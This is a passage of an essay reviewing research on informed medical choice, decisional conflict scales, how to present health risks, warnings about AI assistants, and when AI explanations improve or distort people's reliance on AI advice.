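People can also feel untroubled because they have barely noticed they are making a decision. Lust and colleagues surveyed 894 women who had chosen the pregnancy scan, after their counselling but before the scan. About 55% of those the researchers could classify had made an informed choice. The median decisional conflict score was 12.5 among these women and 18.8 among those whose choices were uninformed. The difference was statistically significant, but both medians were well below 25, so the cut-off would not have flagged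 a typical woman in either group. The two groups had the same median score on the uncertainty subscale.

But most of the uninformed choices in this study were unlike Rosa's. Of the 376 uninformed choices, 290 were classed that way only because the woman had not weighed up the pros and cons, and 84 involved poor knowledge. Under the original measure, which does not require weighing up, about 90% of the women would have been classed as making an informed choice, instead of 55%. The scan is free and nearly everyone has it, so many women may have known what it was for and seen nothing to deliberate about.

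Feelings about values can be misleading too. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Everyone read the same information. One group then went straight to the questionnaire, while a second group first ranked six features of treatment by importance. A third group first compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments, such as one with severe side effects but near-certain success and one with few side effects but less certain success. A program chose each pair based on the person's earlier answers, then showed them which features seemed to matter most to them.

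The comparison exercise did not make people feel significantly clearer about their values or less conflicted. Average conflict scores were 24.6 with this exercise, 20.7 with the ranking exercise and 20.2 with neither. But people who did the comparisons were more likely to prefer the treatment that fitted their priorities. The odds of such a match were 0.42 times as high for people who did neither exercise.

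If this result is right, an exercise can improve a choice without the person noticing. The evidence is shaky, though, because Yılmaz and colleagues devised the measure of matching after collecting the data, and nobody was facing a real decision. They also worked out people's priorities from the imaginary treatments in the comparison group but from rankings in the other groups, so some of the difference may come from the method. They suspect that participants in every group felt clear about their values partly because they had just read about the options.

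### Whether lower conflict is a good goal

Now suppose that Rosa's neighbour Martin gets all eight knowledge questions right. He knows that the kit prevents few deaths and causes many false alarms, but is unsure which matters more to him. He has thrown the kit away but still wonders about it. He scores 0 on the informed subscale, but his other answers bring his total to 25 points, which gives 25 ÷ 16 × 25, or about 39 out of 100. Unlike Rosa's score, his is high enough to count as a problem by the usual cut-offs.

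Because of cases like this, Nelson, Han and colleagues object in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids* to judging aids by whether they reduce decisional conflict. Doing so assumes that conflict is bad for decisions, when thinking properly about outcomes and goals may increase it. Some choices are also simply hard, and *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* mentions a study in which people making decisions for relatives in intensive care scored higher on uncertainty than on any other subscale. In an exploratory analysis, Yılmaz and colleagues also found that their comparison exercise raised conflict among people who considered themselves good with numbers but lowered it among those who did not.

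O'Connor accepts that some conflict comes from the difficulty of the choice itself. On this view, aids should reduce the part that comes from missing information, unclear values or lack of support. There is also evidence that people with high scores are struggling. O'Connor cites research by Sun in which, for each unit increase in the score, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay, 5 times more likely to express regret and 3 times more likely to fail a knowledge test. A unit here is presumably one step on the five-point answer scale, or 25 points out of 100, because a single point could not plausibly have effects that large. In research by Gattellari and Ward, patients were 19% more likely to blame their doctor for a bad outcome for each unit increase, after allowing for what they knew.

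Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who disagree with "I feel sure about what to choose" and "I expect to stick with my decision" are more or less saying that they may delay or change their minds. The link with regret has a similar weakness. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors*, a 2026 study of cancer patients with devices for long-term access to a vein, found more regret among patients with more conflict. But the patients filled in both questionnaires at the same time, after the procedure, and the researchers warn that the two scales may partly measure the same thing. Delay is also not always a failure, because someone who waits may be using the time to find out more.

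The critics seem to be right that low conflict should not be a goal in itself. A lower score is welcome if knowledge has also risen, as it did on average in the Cochrane trials, but on its own it could mean that an aid has left more people in Rosa's position. The defenders still have a good case for using the scale to find people who want help. A doctor who saw Martin's score could offer to talk with him about what worries him, although Rosa's score would not lead a doctor to do the same for her.

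The timing of the questionnaire also matters, because good information might make people less sure at first and more sure later. According to *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years*, most studies did not report when in the decision they measured conflict, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

### How little researchers agree

Sprosen and colleagues found no standard way to measure informed choice. They examined 16 systematic reviews covering at least 456 separate studies, and no two reviews defined the same concept in the same way. In one review, 36 studies of cancer screening used 131 different measures. Researchers often wrote their own instruments instead of using existing ones, and frequently gave little evidence that the new ones worked. They also tended to measure the easier parts of informed choice. In a 2021 review of 49 decision aid trials, 36 tested knowledge but only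 12 checked whether people's choices matched their values, although nearly everyone includes this match in the definition of a good decision.

Researchers can therefore easily pick a flattering measure without meaning to mislead. In *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder*, Mohamed-Ahmed, Rantell and colleagues (2026) gave 25 women a 39-page aid about bladder treatments and later asked them to complete the Decisional Conflict Scale. All the women had low conflict, and the researchers interpreted their low scores on the informed subscale as a sign that the aid had improved understanding. The study had no comparison group and no knowledge test. The women may well have understood their options, but Rosa would also have scored low on that subscale.

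Sprosen and colleagues describe a more useful model, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, for people who have agreed to take part in medical research. It has 20 factual questions and 14 that ask people to rate their own understanding, with each part scored separately out of 100. The scoring is debatable, since "unsure" earns half marks on the factual questions, whereas Lust and colleagues gave no marks for it. But researchers can see both what people know and what they think they know. Even the Patient Decision Aids Research Group's *Evaluation Measures*, the Ottawa collection that includes the Decisional Conflict Scale, has separate tools for knowledge and realistic expectations.

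If researchers only have users rate how well they understood an AI assistant's explanation, their study has much the same limitation as the bladder study. To find out whether users understood the explanation, researchers have to ask questions that users can get wrong.

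## Experiments on how to present a risk

Patient decision aids nearly doubled the share of people who could state the chance of an outcome correctly, but readers also respond to how a writer words that chance. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people have a stroke each year, and a daily pill lowers this to 1 in 1,000. A writer could truthfully say that the pill halves the risk, that it prevents one stroke a year for every 1,000 people who take it, or that 999 people in 1,000 avoid a stroke with the pill and 998 without it.

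In 2021 nine experts wrote guidance for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration on how to present risks in patient decision aids. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) covers the basics, and *Current challenges when using numbers in patient decision aids* (Trevena, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) covers harder topics such as the size of a treatment's effect. The experts chose the studies themselves, but the Making Numbers Meaningful project has since searched systematically for experiments that compared ways of giving health numbers to lay people. In *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) checked the guidance's 35 recommendations against 1,119 findings from that search. They found no evidence against any recommendation, but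 only weak or incomplete support for many. Zikmund-Fisher also helped write the guidance, so the review is not fully independent of it.

### Three ways to describe one benefit

A change in risk can be presented as the two risks, the difference between them, or a relative change, such as "halves your risk". The relative change is the most persuasive. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), part of the Making Numbers Meaningful review, collected 17 findings on how the wording affects people's intention to act. In 14 of them, people were more inclined to act when they read the relative change than when they read one of the other wordings. The other three found no significant effect. People also judge a treatment to be more effective when they read the relative change.

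Saying that a pill halves the risk of stroke leaves out the starting risk. This description fits a pill that cuts the risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and one that cuts it from 400 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000, but the first prevents one stroke per 1,000 people and the second prevents 200. Adding the starting risk ("2 in 1,000 people have a stroke, and the pill halves that") still leaves the reader to do the arithmetic, and Trevena and colleagues see no advantage in it and advise against it.

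Relative figures do have one use, which is comparing treatments. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people were better at picking the more effective treatment from relative reductions than from absolute ones. That makes sense, because if two pills treat the same risk, the one that cuts it by 50% is more effective than the one that cuts it by 25%. But the evidence is weak, and people can know which pill is more effective without knowing whether either is worth taking.

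Readers told the absolute change, such as "one fewer stroke per 1,000", conclude that the benefit is small. Some will decide not to take a daily pill, which is reasonable for a small benefit. Trevena and colleagues recommend giving the risk with and without treatment, the difference between them, or both.

A writer could also say that 1,000 people must take the pill for a year to prevent one stroke, a figure doctors call the number needed to treat. In six of seven findings, this format made people less willing to act than other formats did. Trevena and colleagues advise against it too, partly because they think it leads people to overestimate the benefit. That is hard to reconcile with the six findings, since people who overestimate a benefit should be more willing to take the treatment. Their other reason, that people understand the format poorly, is a better one.

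The third wording, 999 against 998, describes the benefit as a gain. It makes the pill look almost useless because the number of people without a stroke rises by only about a tenth of one percent, even though the number of strokes falls by half. Benda and colleagues rate the evidence as strong that describing a treatment as reducing a bad outcome attracts more people than describing it as increasing a good one, but their rating rests on only three findings, one of which showed no effect. In another experiment, people were better at identifying the better option from the percentages who died than from the percentages who survived.

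*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two trials with biomedical students and consumers, in which neither the framing nor the number format affected understanding of the summaries. This may not contradict the experiments in which wording mattered, because someone can report the figures correctly under either framing and still find one version more appealing. For graphs of survival over time, Bonner and colleagues recommend showing deaths as well as survivors. A sentence can also give both figures, for example "Without the pill, 2 people in 1,000 have a stroke and 998 do not. With the pill, 1 has a stroke and 999 do not."

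### Percentages, counts and words

The writer also has to choose a format for the risks themselves.

| Format | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Count out of a fixed number | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Words | Rare | Rare |

Both the guidance and the later review advise against the "1 in X" format in the third row. To compare the two risks, a reader has to notice that the larger number stands for the smaller risk. The format also makes a risk seem higher than other formats do, an effect Bonner and colleagues describe as small but consistent.

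The choice between percentages and counts is less settled. Four of five findings in the review showed that people calculate differences more easily from counts such as "2 in 1,000". But in a large experiment by Woloshin and Schwartz, people answered questions about a table of drug effects better when it gave percentages. PIF (2023), a UK body that advises producers of health information, tells writers to use counts rather than percentages, but this evidence is too mixed to support such firm advice. The case for counts is stronger when a risk is as small as the one in the example, because people find percentages below 1% hard to understand. Long decimals are also hard to remember. In one large experiment, people's recall of a percentage got worse with each extra digit after the decimal point, up to three. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker,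 Benda and colleagues, 2025) rates this experiment as highly credible.

Whichever format the writer uses, readers need to know whom the figure describes. Bonner and colleagues imagine a doctor who tells a patient that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients will have one, but the patient may think that something will go wrong in 30% of her own sexual encounters.

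The time span can affect how large a benefit looks as much as the format does. If the yearly risk stays the same, about 20 in 1,000 people will have a stroke over ten years without the pill and about 10 with it, so the pill now prevents about ten strokes per 1,000 people. Either span is accurate, but a leaflet that gave the benefit over ten years and the side effects over one would exaggerate the benefit relative to the side effects. Bonner and colleagues therefore recommend using one time span and one denominator for every option. If researchers followed one outcome for five years and another for ten, the writer should use the five-year figures for both.

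Experienced writers often break the rule that statistics should be displayed in a similar way for each option. *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids*, a review of aids on treatment for early breast cancer, found that only 5 of the 16 aids with statistics followed it.

Words such as "rare" are worse than all the numerical formats here, because the same word can describe both risks and hide the benefit completely. Readers also disagree about what the words mean. *Words or numbers?* pooled ten randomized trials of short drug leaflets that described side effects in either words or figures. People who read the words overestimated the risk. Some patients still prefer words because they seem easier to understand.

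PIF advises putting a figure beside every "rare" or "common". Bonner and colleagues are more cautious, since some newer studies suggest that a word and a figure together can also lead to overestimates. A figure alone leaves people who are less comfortable with numbers to work out whether 2 in 1,000 is a lot. A label such as "low risk" would help them, but it would also make part of the judgement for them. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found the evidence on such labels weak.

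### Pictures and doubtful figures

An icon array is a grid of small figures in which the coloured ones stand for the people affected. For the stroke pill, the writer would draw two grids of 1,000 figures, with two coloured in the first and one in the second. A reader sees both the people who have strokes and the people who don't, so the picture combines the loss and gain framings.

If a picture leaves out the uncoloured figures, the reader sees only two people next to one, which gives the same impression as "halves your risk". Benda and colleagues rate the evidence as strong that people see a larger benefit in such pictures and are more willing to act on them. Bar charts can mislead in a similar way. If a chart of the number of people without a stroke started its scale at 997, the bar for 999 would be twice as tall as the bar for 998.

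Even a complete icon array may not be neutral. There is moderate evidence that two full grids side by side make people more willing to act than numbers alone, although adding the grids to a pair of risks doesn't seem to change how large people think the difference is. Readers' preferences are not much help in choosing a picture, because readers tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays whether or not they understand bar charts better. An assistant could easily produce animated or interactive graphics, but the project's own commentary on them is titled *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

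All these formats present 2 in 1,000 as if it were certain. But nobody knows which two people will have a stroke, and the figure itself may be wrong, because the trial behind it might be compatible with anything from no strokes prevented to two. Bonner and colleagues call understanding both uncertainties arguably essential to an informed decision. They advise caution in presenting uncertainty about the figure, however, since people find it unpleasant and hard to understand, and tend to avoid options with doubtful evidence. The best way to explain it is unclear, and Benda and colleagues found no experiments on how to show uncertainty about the difference between two risks. Adding "perhaps none" to "one fewer stroke" is more honest, but there is little evidence about how readers will interpret it.

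### Whether people pick the better drug

Most of these experiments measured what people thought of a treatment or whether they intended to take it, which does not show whether they decided well. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) came closer to measuring the quality of decisions in two randomized trials of the drug facts box, a table that shows what happened to people who took a drug and to similar people who did not. Their box for the sleeping pill Lunesta shows that people given the drug fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for people given a sugar pill, and slept 37 minutes longer.

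The Doctor Will See You Now describes two trials in which adults aged 35 to 70 received printed advertisements for two drugs and posted back their answers. One group's advertisements had the usual brief summary, and the other group's had a facts box. The first trial, with 231 people, used advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better than the other. The second, with 219 people, used advertisements for drugs to prevent heart attacks.

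Dartmouth Medicine reports that 70% of the people with boxes recognized that one heartburn drug was a lot more effective than the other, compared with 8% of the control group. Woloshin and Schwartz told WNIN (2014) that 68% of those with boxes chose the better drug when asked which they would take. Most of the control group chose the other drug, according to a passage of the trial report that HCPLive quotes. In the prevention trial, 72% of people with boxes and 9% of controls correctly stated how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among the controls, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. The same error about the stroke pill would mean thinking it prevented ten or more strokes per 1,000 people.

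The heartburn decision was close to checkable, because one drug was clearly better at relieving the symptom. Woloshin and Schwartz say that, by contrast, some people might think Lunesta's benefits are worth taking a drug for and others might not, and that the Lunesta box is meant to let them judge.

These are large effects, but the control group lacked the figures that the questions were about. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most studies of such boxes had no comparison group with the same content, so they cannot separate the effect of the table from the effect of the information in it. Studies that presented the same figures in a table and in sentences have had mixed results. Ancker and colleagues describe one trial in which people found specific risks and benefits more easily in a table, and two similar experiments by another team, only one of which favoured the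 table. The safest reading of the 2009 trials is that people choose better with the relevant figures than without them, and that a simple table is one good way to supply them.

### Five drugs and the same data in three formats

Ostinelli, Efthimiou and colleagues (2026), in *Communication of information on benefits and harms of multiple competing medical interventions*, gave every group the same figures and changed only the presentation. They randomly assigned 2,178 adults, of whom 1,702 finished. Participants imagined being a patient choosing between five fictional drugs for social anxiety. They saw how each drug affected five outcomes, including quality of life, headache and nausea, and read what the patient cared about. The best drug normally depends on the patient's preferences, but the researchers had fixed these, so they could name one drug as correct in advance.

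One group saw the table that Cochrane uses to summarize its findings, which is mostly text and numbers. Another saw a Kilim plot, which shows all the drugs side by side in a single table with graphical elements. The third saw Vitruvian plots, which show each drug's results as a coloured chart.

| | Cochrane table | Kilim plot | Vitruvian plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct drug | 26% | 39% | 53% |
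| Chose a drug with missing evidence | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| Answered "I don't know" | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decisional conflict, out of 100 | 32.1 | 21.9 | 20.9 |
| Felt prepared to talk to a clinician, out of 100 | 59.2 | 71.8 | 68.3 |

Someone picking one of the five drugs at random would be right 20% of the time, so the Cochrane table was not much better than guessing.

Decisional conflict, the trial's main outcome, was almost equal for the two plots, and people with the Kilim plot felt slightly better prepared. A researcher using only these questionnaires would have had no reason to prefer the Vitruvian plot, even though it led many more people to the correct drug. The average conflict score with the Kilim plot was below 25, a range in which people are expected to carry out their decisions, according to O'Connor's manual, but 61% of that group did not choose the correct drug. Across the trial,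 people who chose correctly scored only 3.2 points lower on conflict than those who did not, after statistical adjustment.

The Vitruvian plot's advantage over the Kilim plot may depend on the puzzle. One of the wrong drugs had no data on an outcome that mattered to the patient, and people with the Kilim plot chose it far more often than people with the Vitruvian plot. That difference is about as large as the whole difference in correct answers, so the Vitruvian plot might have done no better if the evidence on every drug had been complete. But real evidence often has gaps, and this result is one of the few signs that showing those gaps can improve a choice.

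Several of the researchers had also helped to invent the Vitruvian plot. More people dropped out with the Cochrane table (28%) than with either plot (19%), and if those who left were the ones who struggled, the 26% makes the table look better than it is. Ostinelli and colleagues made the task difficult on purpose, and nobody was choosing a drug for themselves. Even so, about half of the people given the most successful format got the answer wrong, which is a reason not to expect any chart to replace a conversation.

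### What an assistant has to choose

An assistant makes all these choices again in every reply. If asked whether the stroke pill works, it might say that the pill halves the risk, but if asked how many strokes the pill prevents, it might say one per 1,000 people.

Trevena and colleagues cite a review which found that many US guidelines on cancer screening and prevention gave benefits as relative changes and harms as absolute ones. Language models learn from text of this kind, so they may reproduce the imbalance, which would be especially worth checking for. Suppose the stroke pill also causes serious bleeding in 1 extra person per 1,000 each year. The reply "it halves your risk of a stroke, and the extra risk of serious bleeding is only 1 in 1,000" would be true, but the reader would probably see a large benefit and a tiny harm, even though the pill causes one serious bleed for every stroke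 it prevents.

This is a guess about assistants that an audit would need to check. Auditors would ask a model the same question many times in different words and count how often its replies give the starting risk, use the same denominator and time span for benefits and harms, and put a figure to words such as "rare". Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can answer the question "How many people out of 1,000?", but a user who finds "halves your risk" clear has no reason to ask it.

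### Warnings about the assistant itself

Using an AI assistant also carries risk, which companies usually describe only in words. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is vague in the same way as "rare", because a reader can't tell whether it means one wrong answer in ten or one in a thousand.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested fuller warnings in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. A control group of 116 saw only the standard line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each with a type of risk, an example of a bad reply to a health question and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some cards covered general risks of language models, and others covered risks specific to health. Some people also read cards on why the risks arise, for example that a model generates text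 from probabilities. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with replies from ChatGPT, and answered questions about their trust in such assistants.

The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a small to medium effect of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, but the explanations of why risks arise made no significant difference. People also became less inclined to prefer an assistant to a search engine for medical questions, though not for emotional companionship.

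Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use an assistant, but confidence was about the same with the cards (3.85) as without them (3.97). The researchers regard this as a shortcoming of the warnings, but more confidence would not have been good for everybody. In the control group, the people who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI were the most confident and the most trusting. With the cards, confidence rose only among people who did well on the quiz, and it fell among those who don't enjoy analytical thinking. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that a warning is most useful to people who already know something about the subject.

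The experiment did not measure reliance. People who trust an assistant less might reject more of its wrong answers, or they might reject more of its answers whether right or wrong, which would not make them more discerning. No health professional checked the five ChatGPT replies, so it is unclear how much trust they deserved.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that a warning could give figures, as a drug facts box does, because people can ask a general assistant anything and nobody can count how often its answers lead to harm. For a narrow task, such as telling melanomas from harmless moles, researchers can at least count a system's errors and report them out of 100. Without such figures, the people who read the cards had little to help them decide what to do in a particular case. Many commented that they should verify important information, but they rarely mentioned what they would verify or how.

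## When an explanation can improve a decision, in theory

Lay users often have little besides an assistant's explanation to help them check its answer. Whether the explanation improves their decisions depends on how often the assistant is right and on how the explanation changes their acceptance of right and wrong answers.

### The arithmetic of following advice

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an assistant gives the right one with probability p. The user accepts right answers at rate a and rejects wrong ones at rate r. The user can end up right by accepting when the assistant is right, which happens in p × a of cases, or by rejecting when it is wrong, which happens in (1 − p) × r of cases. Adding the two gives

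accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Discernment is a − (1 − r), because the user accepts wrong answers at rate 1 − r. Discernment does not depend on p, so an explanation can raise accuracy while lowering discernment, or the reverse, as in this invented example.

| | Answer alone | Answer with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (a) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers rejected (r) | 50% | 30% |
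| Discernment | 30 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy if the assistant is right 80% of the time | 74% | 78% |
| Accuracy if the assistant is right 50% of the time | 65% | 60% |

With the explanation, people accept 10 more of every 100 right answers, but also 20 more of every 100 wrong ones. If p is the assistant's accuracy, the gain and the loss cancel out when p × 0.10 = (1 − p) × 0.20, which gives p = 2/3. If the assistant is right more often than that, people become more accurate on average, even though they become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

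With the better assistant, these people would have been most accurate, at 80%, if they had accepted every answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If people can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises as they accept more of its answers but never exceeds the AI's own. To beat the AI, they have to correct more errors than they introduce.

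Schoeffer and colleagues also show that the same accuracy can result from very different decisions. In their hypothetical case, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people accept half of its recommendations at random, so they make the right decision 50% of the time. One explanation lowers acceptance to 30% and another raises it to 90%, but with either one, people make the right decision 60% of the time. They reject every wrong recommendation and more than half of the right ones with the first explanation, but accept every wrong one with the second.

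### Explanations that make errors easy to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets people check the AI's answer. In its clearest example, the AI says there is a way through a maze and explains its answer by drawing a line from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the line, people have to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. This check is better at confirming the answer than refuting it, because there may be another path even if the line crosses a wall.

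Their contrasting example is a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are in the review and are favourable, so the explanation looks sound, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film. The user has to read the whole review to find that out, which was the original task.

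To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's answer and a confidence score were enough without an explanation. The difference is large, but they sorted the comparisons after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of opinion.

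The argument is discouraging for lay users, because checking an explanation takes knowledge. Everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall. The man with the darkened mole can look at his arm and confirm that the border is uneven, but he can't confirm how often an uneven border means melanoma. He may then feel that he has checked the assistant's whole answer when he has checked only the easy part. He can check more of an answer about his lease. If the assistant says that his landlord must give 30 days' notice and quotes the clause, he can find and read the clause, although he may not know whether a local law overrides it.

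Spotting an error is also less useful when there are many possible answers, since rejecting one doesn't reveal the right one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, with explanations so clear that people always know when it is wrong. People would still have to answer on their own the other 90% of the time, so someone who is right 80% of the time alone would improve only to 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time would improve to 55%.

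For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than whether people can check the answer.

### Whether checking is worth the trouble

People who could check an explanation don't always do so. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without doing either.

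The researchers tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In the largest mazes, people who also saw the AI's path highlighted were less likely to accept a wrong exit than people who saw only its answer. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help in mazes of any size, presumably because following them was about as tedious as solving the maze. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong exit, but it was shown to only 15 people. People also over-relied on the AI less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent.

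These studies show that people will use an explanation when it is easy to check and the check is conclusive. But the researchers had made every wrong path cross a wall, so anyone who looked carefully could find the error. An assistant's wrong answers don't contain a guaranteed sign of error like this. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4V write reasons for a classifier's wrong diagnoses, the reasons could point to real irregularities in a harmless mole. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself, and suggests that they build some.

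The cost-benefit account is more encouraging about motivation, because someone worried about melanoma has a much stronger reason to check than a crowdworker with 50 cents at stake. But he may still not know what an uneven border means.

### The most an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it could improve a decision. The researcher first lists the possible states of the world, the possible actions and a payoff for each combination. For the mole, the states might be "melanoma" and "harmless", and the actions "see a doctor" and "wait". The researcher then works out how well an ideal reasoner would do, meaning one who knows exactly how often each pattern of evidence goes with each state and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. This leads to three quantities:

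- The potential gain is the ideal reasoner's average payoff when it can examine each case, minus its payoff when it has to treat every case alike.
- The unused gain is the part of this that people's own unaided decisions don't already capture.
- The actual effect is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their payoff without it.

If the unused gain is small, there is little point in running the experiment, because even a perfect explanation could hardly help.

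Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner. A program computes a heat map from the image and the prediction, so someone who has both, and can extract everything in them, learns nothing from the map. Explanations can help people only because people are not ideal reasoners, and lay users are far enough from ideal to have much to gain. The man has a photograph of his mole but can't read it as a dermatologist would. An assistant can also supply the general medical knowledge that he lacks and an ideal reasoner has by definition.

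The researchers applied their method to data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, which they could already do well. The explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgements, so the unused gain from them was close to zero. Their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. In the other experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

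A third kind of explanation in the hotel experiment highlighted words at random, which gave no information about whether a review was fake, yet it raised accuracy by 7 points. The most likely reason is that the highlights made people accept more answers from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Most of the benefit of the genuine highlights may therefore also have come from persuading people to accept the AI's answers.

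Guo and colleagues argue, against Fok and Weld, that information can improve a decision even if it doesn't let anyone verify the answer. For example, it can reveal that the system is unreliable and so prompt people to use their own knowledge. This seems right. If an assistant says that the photo is too blurry to judge the mole's border, the man learns nothing about whether the mole is dangerous, but he has a good reason to show it to a doctor. Verification is still the most direct way to catch a wrong answer.

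### Why reasons can persuade without informing

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people find explanations convincing even when they learn nothing from them. The evidence is best for length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely it was that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were right. Some answers had only a statement of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and others also had a short or long explanation. The median length was 9 words for statements of certainty and between 64 and 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model.

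People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people had rated the right one higher in confidence 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% is small enough to be chance. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the researchers had chosen many questions that the models got wrong, so the size of the effect may differ today.

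The experiment doesn't show why length has this effect. People may take a long answer as a sign of competence, as they might when a person has a lot to say. They may also have been responding to the additional reasons in the long explanations. They paid at least some attention to the content, because "I am not sure" lowered their confidence considerably.

Arguments can sway people even about things they already know. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. The ratings shifted when people read a language model's arguments for or against an answer. This shows that the arguments persuaded people, but the study measured ratings rather than decisions. The shifts were not necessarily mistakes either, since a good argument should change people's minds.

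Fluency, or how easily a text reads, is another possible cause. People may believe an explanation because it is easy to follow. This would matter a great deal for AI assistants, which write equally smooth prose whether they are right or wrong. But Steyvers and colleagues varied length and expressed certainty, not fluency, so this remains a conjecture for AI explanations. Testing it would require giving people the same reasons in smooth and clumsy prose.

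People have an illusion of understanding when they feel they understand something better than they do. The man with the mole might finish a clear paragraph about melanoma feeling able to judge moles, when he has only followed someone else's judgement of one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found no correlation between how competent people felt after working with an AI and how much they had learned. We would expect this if the illusion were common, but it is weak evidence, because people could be underestimating their competence as often as they overestimate it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with a model's help were overconfident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they were less confident with the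 model's explanations than with passages retrieved by a search.

More persuasive writing doesn't always distort confidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two prediction tasks and found no evidence that calibration differed substantially between the conditions. Calibration depended more on the task than on the style of explanation.

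### The case for deferring to the assistant

Fok and Weld think people's reliance on an AI should be judged by their strategy rather than by the outcome. Under their proposal, following the AI is appropriate whenever it is more likely than the person to be right, even if the person ends up accepting a wrong answer, which has counted as a failure so far. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible even if this happens to be the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld compare this to seeing the best doctor in the world and having an unlucky outcome.

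This argument gets stronger as assistants improve. Suppose an assistant makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers and a user catches 8 of them. If the user also rejects more than 8 of the 990 right answers, accepting every answer would have been more accurate. Few lay users could catch that many errors while rejecting so few right answers.

People also seem to defer less than they should. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets of people deciding with AI advice, on tasks ranging from identifying skin cancer to spotting fake videos. Some of the people were doctors and others had no training. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in roughly 62% of disagreements, so people would have been right that often if they had always switched.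 They were actually right about 52% of the time, by a rough calculation from the same averages.

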